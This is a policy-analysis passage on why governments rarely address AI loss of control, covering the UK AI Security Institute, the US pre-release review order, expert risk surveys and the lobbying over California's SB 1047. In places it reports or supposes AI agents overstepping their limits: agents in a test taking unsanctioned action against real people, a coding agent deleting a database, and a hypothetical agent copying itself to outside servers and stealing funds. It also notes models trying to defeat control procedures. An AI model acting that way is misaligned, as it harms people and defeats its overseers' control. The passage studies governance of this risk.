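Security agencies usually start by asking who might attack, what the attackers can do and how to stop them. A loss-of-control scenario may involve no human attacker. An institute organised around hostile actors could therefore test how well a model helps a terrorist but never test what the model does on its own.

The announcements partly support this objection. Kyle's Munich speech was about people who would use AI against Britain, and the only task Lutnick set on covert behaviour concerned foreign systems. A small budget could make the imbalance worse. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the American centre's budget at about $10 million a year. With so little to spend, officials will probably start with threats they already know how to test for, which tend to come from people.

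Other critics of the security frame worried about the institute's general priorities or about military use. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who saw the British government "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to closer ties with the defence ministry because the most advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities that could threaten national security. Someone could accept both criticisms and still think that AISI studies loss of control well.

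Thinking in terms of enemies can even help with active loss of control, because researchers who assume that a system is merely faulty might never test whether it would hide the fault. The procedures of AISI's control team are meant to work even if the model tries to defeat them, much as a bank protects itself against its own employees without assuming that most of them are thieves.

Security tests can also reveal failures that they weren't designed to find. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that, during a routine test of cyber skills, agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) identifies the models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. AISI studies how to contain AI systems, so its failure to contain these agents reflects badly on its precautions. It changed its test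 procedures and described the incident as part of "a shift in the risk landscape", in which harm can arise without deliberate misuse.

The objection is much stronger for passive loss of control. When a welfare agency lays off its caseworkers and can no longer operate without its software, nobody has attacked it, and no test of the model would reveal the problem. A security service has little reason to study the agency's staffing. The Lords Library explains passive loss at some length, but the two AISI teams it describes work mainly on active loss.

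### Access to models before release

The same emphasis on hostile actors shapes the American government's access to new models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that deals with cybersecurity and creates a voluntary framework for the most advanced models (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Companies would give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the framework is for the systems most capable of cyberattacks and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

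Under its published remit, the renamed centre is industry's main point of contact for testing, and Kornbluh treats the new testing regime as the centre's own. Tech Times, however, says early access goes to national security agencies. The framework might show how they divide the work, but the White House finalised it in August and was still keeping it secret in the autumn, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether anyone uses the 30 days to look for signs that a model would evade control.

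Choosing models by their cyber skills is a reasonable start, because a system that hacks well is also better equipped to escape. The timing is a bigger problem, because a review tied to release may come too late for an agent its developer already uses internally. The October guidance on control incidents applies during training and evaluation, but it is just as voluntary.

In practice the government has more power over releases than the order suggests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the American models that its control team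 most needs to study.

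## What researchers, officials and the public say they worry about

An official who leaves loss of control out of a bill may never have heard of the risk, may doubt it, or may think somebody else should deal with it. The bill looks the same in all three cases, so the best way to tell them apart is to ask officials what they think. Expert opinion matters too, because if nearly all experts considered the risk negligible, its absence from the law would need little explanation.

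### Expert estimates for 2030

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. The risks came from the same MIT list that Hung and colleagues used to score federal documents. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. It ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 125 of them said they had expertise on misalignment.

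For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, first assuming nobody added new measures against AI risks, and then assuming governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

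On average, the experts gave misalignment a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe if the world took pragmatic measures. That was 8 percentage points lower than their estimate without those measures, which was therefore about 17%. The table shows these estimates alongside the share of the 684 federal documents that mention each risk.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures | Federal documents that mention it |
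|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 18% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21% | 12% | 16% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 3% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | 37% |
| Environmental harm | over 10% | 12% | 6% |
| Inequality and decline in job quality | over 10% | 11% | 5% |

These figures don't measure the probability of losing control of AI. A misaligned trading system that destroyed $100 billion in an afternoon would count as a catastrophe even if the exchange switched it off the same day. One expert's example of misalignment was a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database, which Stix and colleagues would call only a deviation. Some of the most severe scenarios may also fall under dangerous capabilities, a category that includes harm from misaligned systems.

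The absolute numbers are probably too high. Experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic measures. People who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may put a few in each, whatever they believe. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

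An average can also hide wide disagreement. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2% but a median of 5%. At least half of the researchers thought the chance was 5% or less, and a more worried minority pulled the mean up. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and that misalignment was among the risks with more disagreement.

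Experts gave misalignment and competitive dynamics about the same chance of causing a catastrophe, but more than six times as many federal documents mention competitive dynamics as mention misalignment. Even fewer mention the concentration of power, which experts thought at least as likely to end in catastrophe, so drafters did not single out misalignment for neglect. Most drafters wrote before the experts gave these estimates, so they could not have taken them into account.

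The estimates are also relevant to the argument that officials were right to rank loss of control low because no known rule would reduce the risk much. The experts thought cost-effective measures would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from misalignment. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those measures vague, so each expert could imagine a different package. The experts were fairly confident that something would help, but their estimates don't identify a specific measure that a legislator could put in a bill.

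When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, misalignment did not make the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power at 24%. Over-reliance on AI, which is close to passive loss of control, came eighth on this list but only 20th by expected severity.

### Why some experts are not worried

Even people who build AI systems often know little about research on controlling them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested 111 AI experts on AI safety terms and found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

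Experts who knew less were also less concerned. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 41% of the experts who were less familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew the subject.

The evidence that officials would worry more if someone briefed them is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme and would be both well informed and worried. The direction of cause is also unclear, since someone who thinks a field is mistaken has little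 reason to learn its terms. About one in ten of the people invited took part.

Kestin and Soares, by contrast, found that before a Harvard book talk in March 2026, audience members who had read a lot about the risk gave it about the same probability as those who had read little. At the talk, Soares, who heads MIRI, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine then raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

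A briefing might therefore change a newcomer's mind, at least briefly. But these 89 people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a good case for one side may persuade a newcomer whether or not that side is right.

Some experts know the arguments well and still reject them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, it found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts.

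The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do now, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with new dangers, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative systems the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. An official who had read every experiment on current models could still reasonably agree with either of them.

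### What local officials said in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, cities and townships. The first surveyed 524 officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the second surveyed 504 in 2023, after it. The results are dated, because both surveys came before the Bletchley summit and most of the experiments on loss of control.

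When asked about 2025 to 2050, 83% of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 59% expected more political polarisation. Hatz and colleagues do not include loss of control among the effects they summarise. The officials were less sure about larger and more distant dangers. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of war between great powers.

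Most such officials support regulating AI, so hostility to regulation does not explain why they would not address loss of control. Their support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Across both years, 72% favoured regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The word "deployed" excludes AI agents that a company uses only in its own laboratory, but few respondents probably had such agents in mind.

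### Ignorance, doubt and somebody else's job

Lack of knowledge plausibly explains local officials' views at that time. Just over half (52%) said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they did. The question was about AI in general, but officials who knew little about chatbots are unlikely to have known much about systems that evade oversight.

Ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation for why the governments that accepted the passage on control at Bletchley in November 2023 have rarely addressed loss of control in debates on regulation, although individual legislators may still have known nothing about it.

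Doubt about loss of control is easier to find among national officials. NIST excluded "speculative risks", and members of Congress expressed doubts to Governor Newsom before he vetoed SB 1047. These officials had considered the danger, or at least a category that included it, and found the evidence too weak. Their public statements may not show their real reasons, though, since an official who fears ridicule or the cost of regulation can also cite a lack of evidence.

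The third possibility is that officials think the job belongs to someone else. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 57% of respondents thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. A township councillor would be right to think that loss of control is someone else's job. A township can decide whether its police use facial recognition, but it can do very little about an AI system that escapes from a laboratory in another state.

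People at every level can say that someone else should manage the risks of advanced AI. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts who should manage these risks. Both groups most often chose treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs over national governments or companies. But when governments met at summits, they left most of the practical commitments to companies, and companies can say that they need common rules to avoid falling behind competitors.

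The experts in the Delphi study assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert wrote about misalignment that public authorities were "the only actors which can efficiently defuse race dynamics". Saeri and colleagues warn that when many people share a responsibility, nobody may take it on. They add that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

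A survey could separate the three explanations by asking officials whether they had heard of loss of control, how likely they thought it was, and whose job it was to prevent it. A briefing might help officials who do not know about the risk, but those who doubt it would need better evidence, and those who think preventing it is not their job would need a clear remit. An anonymous survey could also test Bachrach and Baratz's idea that some officials are concerned but keep quiet.

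### What the public says

Public opinion gave legislators some support for acting on extreme risks. In May 2023, leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that the world should give reducing the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of the 1,001 American voters YouGov polled that July agreed with it. When a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

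The wording makes the statement easy to agree with, because few people would call preventing extinction unimportant and respondents did not have to give anything up or say what should get lower priority. The statement also covers more than loss of control. Someone might agree with it while thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus.

Surveys that ask about several risks give a more useful picture. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters and experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms. Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but would do more damage if they happened. Voters rated AI risks in general as more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and were more eager to slow AI development. The experts may not be typical of their field, because only 120 of the 8,000 people invited agreed to take part.

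Legislators probably would not have offended many voters by proposing rules against loss of control, but voters who thought job losses and privacy breaches were more likely had little reason to demand such rules first.

### The claim that extinction talk distracts

Some officials may have known about loss of control, taken it seriously and accepted that it was their job, but still left it out because they thought it would take time away from harms already happening. Critics of the debate on existential risk have made this argument for years. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, found that experts were already worried that stories about superintelligence could draw attention away from more pressing issues.

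The argument became prominent after ChatGPT was released. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The editors compared talk of doomsday to "a magician’s sleight of hand" and wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

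Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in 2024, telling the newspaper *El País* that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her along with other critics. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies, regards the warnings as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as biased training data and the loss of privacy.

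Swoboda and colleagues test each step of the argument that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. According to the argument, such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer the public's attention towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for the future.

They find little evidence for any of these steps. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives influence policy in many industries that are not seen as a threat to human survival. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as advanced models.

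Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among the people who wanted the focus to stay on current problems. At least one very large AI company therefore saw no advantage in talking about extinction, which further weakens the claim that such talk suits technology companies.

These replies show that politicians can deal with both kinds of harm, but not that work on one never takes attention from the other. California might have passed stronger rules on discrimination in 2024 if its legislators had spent less of the year on SB 1047, though nobody can test this. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias from training data may do little about existential risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, so critics may want to check the reasoning for themselves.

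Price objects on different grounds. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so dismissing an existential risk requires much stronger evidence than investigating it. This is a good reason for someone in government to study loss of control, but it does not settle how many hearings a committee should devote to the subject, and Price accepts that time and money are limited.

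### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with an opening passage. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

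Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be. As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, where a fall would support the distraction argument.

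| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Estimated effect | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
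| Seriousness (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Seriousness (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven estimates suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as somewhat less serious, but the result just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple testing. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so without the correction some would probably have looked significant by chance.

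The third experiment did not reproduce the fall in concern about present harms. It deserves more weight because it had more participants, and each of them rated every harm instead of one chosen at random. Overall, the headlines do not appear to have consistently reduced this concern. The results don't prove that the effect is exactly zero, and reading five headlines once is very different from following months of news coverage.

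In the third experiment, every group, including the people who had just read about extinction, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Why legislators' time is a separate question

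The participants rated each kind of risk separately, so they could become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about anything else. Legislators can also take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but they have limited time to act on them. Suppose a technology committee has six hearing days left in its session and plans to spend them all on biased hiring software and data protection. After a public letter about extinction, it gives two of those days to advanced AI. Bias and data protection lose a third of their hearings, even though every member may be as worried about bias as before.

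The letter could instead convince party leaders that AI matters more than they had thought, and lead them to give the committee ten days rather than six. Present harms could then get more time than in the original plan. An experiment on public concern cannot show which outcome is more likely, because it does not measure how institutions divide a limited resource.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, draws the same distinction. It counts Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

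American federal documents mention misalignment so rarely that it cannot have displaced many other topics in them, but they do not show how legislators used their hearings and staff time.

Specialised bodies give the critics better examples. The 2026 International AI Safety Report and Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, both dropped bias from their scope but kept loss of control. Talk of extinction may not have caused either change, however, because the report had narrowed its focus to the most capable systems and the British government gave security as its reason.

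Committee calendars would allow a more direct test. Researchers could count the hearing days that legislatures gave to discrimination, privacy and extreme risks before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. They would have to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had come out six months earlier and drew attention to all kinds of AI. An experiment with legislative staff could avoid that problem. Half the staff would read a briefing on loss of control, then everyone would divide ten hearing days among the AI issues facing their committee.

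## Who advises and lobbies regulators

Legislative staff get much of their advice on AI from outside government, including from researchers, companies, investors, trade associations and campaigners. This reliance could keep loss of control out of the law even if no official were hostile to the subject. Researchers who study it might rarely reach officials, or companies might argue more effectively against new rules than anyone else argues for them. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most advanced AI models, is a useful case because the main participants set out their positions in public letters.

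### How often safety and ethics researchers work together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to check the title and abstract of each matching paper, and discarded papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

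Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 that mixed the two. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers, and studied the 4,564 who had written at least two.

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of collaborations between researchers in the same field, which was 83.1%. The share would have been about half if these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, so their preference for co-authors in their own field is strong.

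However, the 83.1% seems to cover only authors who stay in one field, and 51% of the 4,564 authors had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller also give separate rates for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%), which combine to exactly 83.1% if the calculation ignores collaborations with mixed authors. The safety keywords also include "jailbreaking", "testing" and "validation", so many of the safety papers probably have little to do with loss of control.

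The study's abstract also claims that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the whole network, so most of the shortest chains between almost any two groups in it would pass through them.

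Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. This is a better sign of a gap, but even this gap is modest, because only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close.

Roytburg and Miller argue that each field gives policymakers an incomplete picture. Co-authorship cannot show this, because it does not measure which researchers meet officials or testify at the same hearings. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed SB 1047, it gave its members material from both fields. It quoted the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at length on discrimination and privacy, and it also quoted the 2023 open letters that called for a pause in AI development and warned of extinction.

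### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. In June 2024 the committee estimated that the computing threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any existing model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model it covered, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down promptly. It barred them from using or releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". It also required yearly compliance audits by an outside auditor from 2026 and allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers.

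Two kinds of critical harm involved misuse or attack: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A third kind covered the same level of harm from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if its conduct would be a crime when done by a human.

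If an agent copied itself to outside servers and emptied bank accounts of $600 million, a court might struggle to decide whether this was theft, because theft requires intent and it would have to determine whether software can intend anything. The bill avoided that question because its test was only whether the same act would be a crime if a person did it. It therefore covered much of active loss of control.

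The bill also covered agents used only inside the company that developed them. The June version banned only commercial or public use of a dangerous model, but the August amendments extended the ban to every use except training, evaluation and legal compliance (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024), so a company could not have used such an agent to work on its own code.

The shutdown duty was less useful because it would not have covered an agent that had copied itself to somebody else's server. It applied only to copies that the developer controlled, because developers of open-source models had objected, fairly, that they could not switch off software on other people's computers.

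### Supporters and opponents

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters and 19 opponents of the bill, and four groups that wanted amendments. Three campaign groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Other supporters included safety research organisations such as Redwood Research, student groups, small technology firms, a few investors and the state council of a large trade union. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which campaign on digital rights, offered support if the bill was amended, so the debate did not simply set ethics concerns against safety concerns.

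Most of the opponents were trade associations, and some, such as the California Land Title Association, had no obvious connection with frontier AI. No leading AI developer appeared on either list under its own name, but some of the associations probably represented developers. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged a "no" vote on behalf of a coalition, mentioned that many members had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments.

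By August the companies were writing in their own names. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks were a national security matter and a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. It suggested that states deal with "potential bias in hiring, deepfakes" and infrastructure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, but Congress had shown little sign of doing so.

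Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, was mainly concerned about start-ups. It objected to fines of 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which would be $20 million and $60 million for a model with a computing cost of $200 million. It also objected to making executives certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, a requirement the legislature removed later that month.

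The firm's claim that existing law already covered the dangers is weaker. It cites laws against weapons of mass destruction, bioweapons and large cyberattacks. Those laws punish people who do such things but do little about a system that acts without anyone's instructions, which the third kind of critical harm was meant to cover.

Other opponents thought the risks were imaginary or less pressing than others. *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a coalition letter published by the think tank R Street, called the harms "entirely theoretical". Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and job losses. Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding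 California Senate Bill 1047* that California considers bills one at a time and that about 30 other AI bills were still moving through the legislature, including several on deepfakes and one on automated decisions.

The best-known researchers to back the bill were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licence and relied on companies to assess their own risks.

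Among the leading developers, Anthropic was the most favourable to the bill, though it at first declined to support it without substantial changes. After the legislature adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. One change removed a proposed state division for frontier models, and another greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic thought such powers too rigid for a young science and preferred to make developers liable for disasters they should have prevented.

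The threat of a lawsuit is a reasonable way to deter misuse, since a company that expects to be sued after a cyberattack has a reason to prevent one. It works less well for the most severe loss-of-control scenarios, because a lawsuit afterward would be of little use. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an order before any harm occurred, but Anthropic listed that power among its concerns too.

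### How the danger changed in the telling

In June the committee's analysis described the bill as strong protection against "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", which it said might result in human extinction. The wording came from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies.

Two months later, Wiener told Lofgren that "Terminator" risks were "not the focus of this legislation", whatever people thought of them. His examples were new pathogens and attacks on the power grid or banks. He complained that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" who believed in science fiction. In their letters, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed weapons and misuse but never mentioned loss of control. The four professors also began with misuse, then added that autonomous agents would make the risks worse.

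The bill still covered autonomous systems, so Wiener had changed how he argued for it more than what it did. This change is some of the better evidence for Bachrach and Baratz's idea that people keep quiet about a concern they expect others to ridicule. Deborah Stone's theory would also explain it, because a terrorist with a pathogen is much easier to describe as a villain than a system that causes harm without being told to. Someone who followed the debate only in August could have missed that the bill had anything to do with loss of control.

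### The veto and what followed

The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly approved it by 41 to 9 in August (Ghaffary, 2024). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September after what Brice (2024) calls an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry.

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people would use a system, applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were actually developing.

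The first objection suggests that the bill should have covered more models, and the second that it should have covered fewer uses. The second also has the same weakness as the EU's high-risk rules, which do not cover an agent that writes code inside a laboratory.

Newsom opened the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's importance to the state in mind. But he did not simply adopt the industry's case. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, said a California-only approach might well be warranted, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. OpenAI had argued nearly the opposite about the role of states. Newsom's preference for evidence and for rules based on how AI is used was closer to what the trade associations wanted, though many officials who had no contact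 with them held the same view.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no annual outside audit. Wiener's office said it codified commitments developers had already made voluntarily. The law still applies only to large developers of the most capable models, so Newsom's objection to singling these out cannot have been decisive. He more likely changed his position because SB 53 placed a lighter burden on companies and because of advice from the academics he had appointed after the veto.

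### Who would have written the standards

SB 1047 left many technical details to standards bodies and auditors. One objection in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology letter was that the guidance the bill relied on did not yet exist. Wiener replied that NIST had just published a detailed draft. But that draft was about misuse, so it would have given an auditor little help in judging whether a model might escape its developer's control.

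Anthropic expected the federal AI Safety Institute to base its guidance on work with companies, including Anthropic, and thought California could then use that guidance in its own rules. The advice would have passed from developers to the institute, then to a state agency and finally to the auditors who inspected the developers. Developers know their systems best, so this isn't improper. But if they chose to talk mostly about weapons, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their letters, the institute, the agency and the auditors might not have raised anything else.

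Oversight bodies can correct for this if their members come from elsewhere. Under the June version of the bill, a five-member board would have supervised the work. The AI industry, the open-source community and academia would each have had one seat, and legislative leaders would have chosen the other two members. The bill reserved no seat for a safety researcher, an ethics researcher or a consumer group, although the academic seat could have gone to any of these.

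The auditors would have had to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". An auditor trained in privacy and discrimination could easily have checked that a developer followed its own protocol, but judging whether the protocol would contain a system that was trying to escape requires different knowledge. Whether auditors acquired that knowledge would have depended on binding requirements that the state's Government Operations Agency would have set but had not yet written.

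IAPP, an association that certifies privacy and AI governance professionals, reported on the dispute over SB 1047, so compliance staff had a chance to hear about it, but news coverage is a poor substitute for training. The syllabuses of professional certificates and the membership lists of standards committees would be better evidence of whether the profession considers loss of control. If the committees consisted mostly of vendors and consultants and the courses covered only bias, privacy and security, compliance staff could overlook loss of control even if nobody lobbied against addressing it.

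### Does industry hide the subject or promote it?

Critics accuse AI companies of keeping loss of control off the agenda because rules against it would be expensive. They also make the opposite accusation, that companies promote the topic because talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from discrimination, privacy violations and other harms they already cause. *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* (Heymans and Heyman, 2024) found that researchers often allege such hidden motives but seldom have a method for testing them. Letters to legislators reveal stated positions, not private aims, but they can still help test the two accusations, which predict different positions.

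| Accusation | What companies should do | Records that fit | Records that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry keeps loss of control off the agenda | Oppose rules on catastrophic risk and belittle or avoid the subject | OpenAI, Google, Meta and many trade associations opposed SB 1047; the companies' letters stressed misuse | Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended bill; heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction |
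| Industry promotes it to avoid rules on present harms | Support rules on catastrophic risk and oppose rules on present harms | OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for regulation in 2023; some companies opposed bills on present harms | Most large developers opposed SB 1047; OpenAI suggested that states regulate hiring bias and deepfakes instead |

SB 1047 is evidence against the second accusation, that companies want legislators to spend their time on catastrophe. The bill was an excellent opportunity for that, but most companies fought it. LAist quotes Meta's warning that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and a similar complaint from Google.

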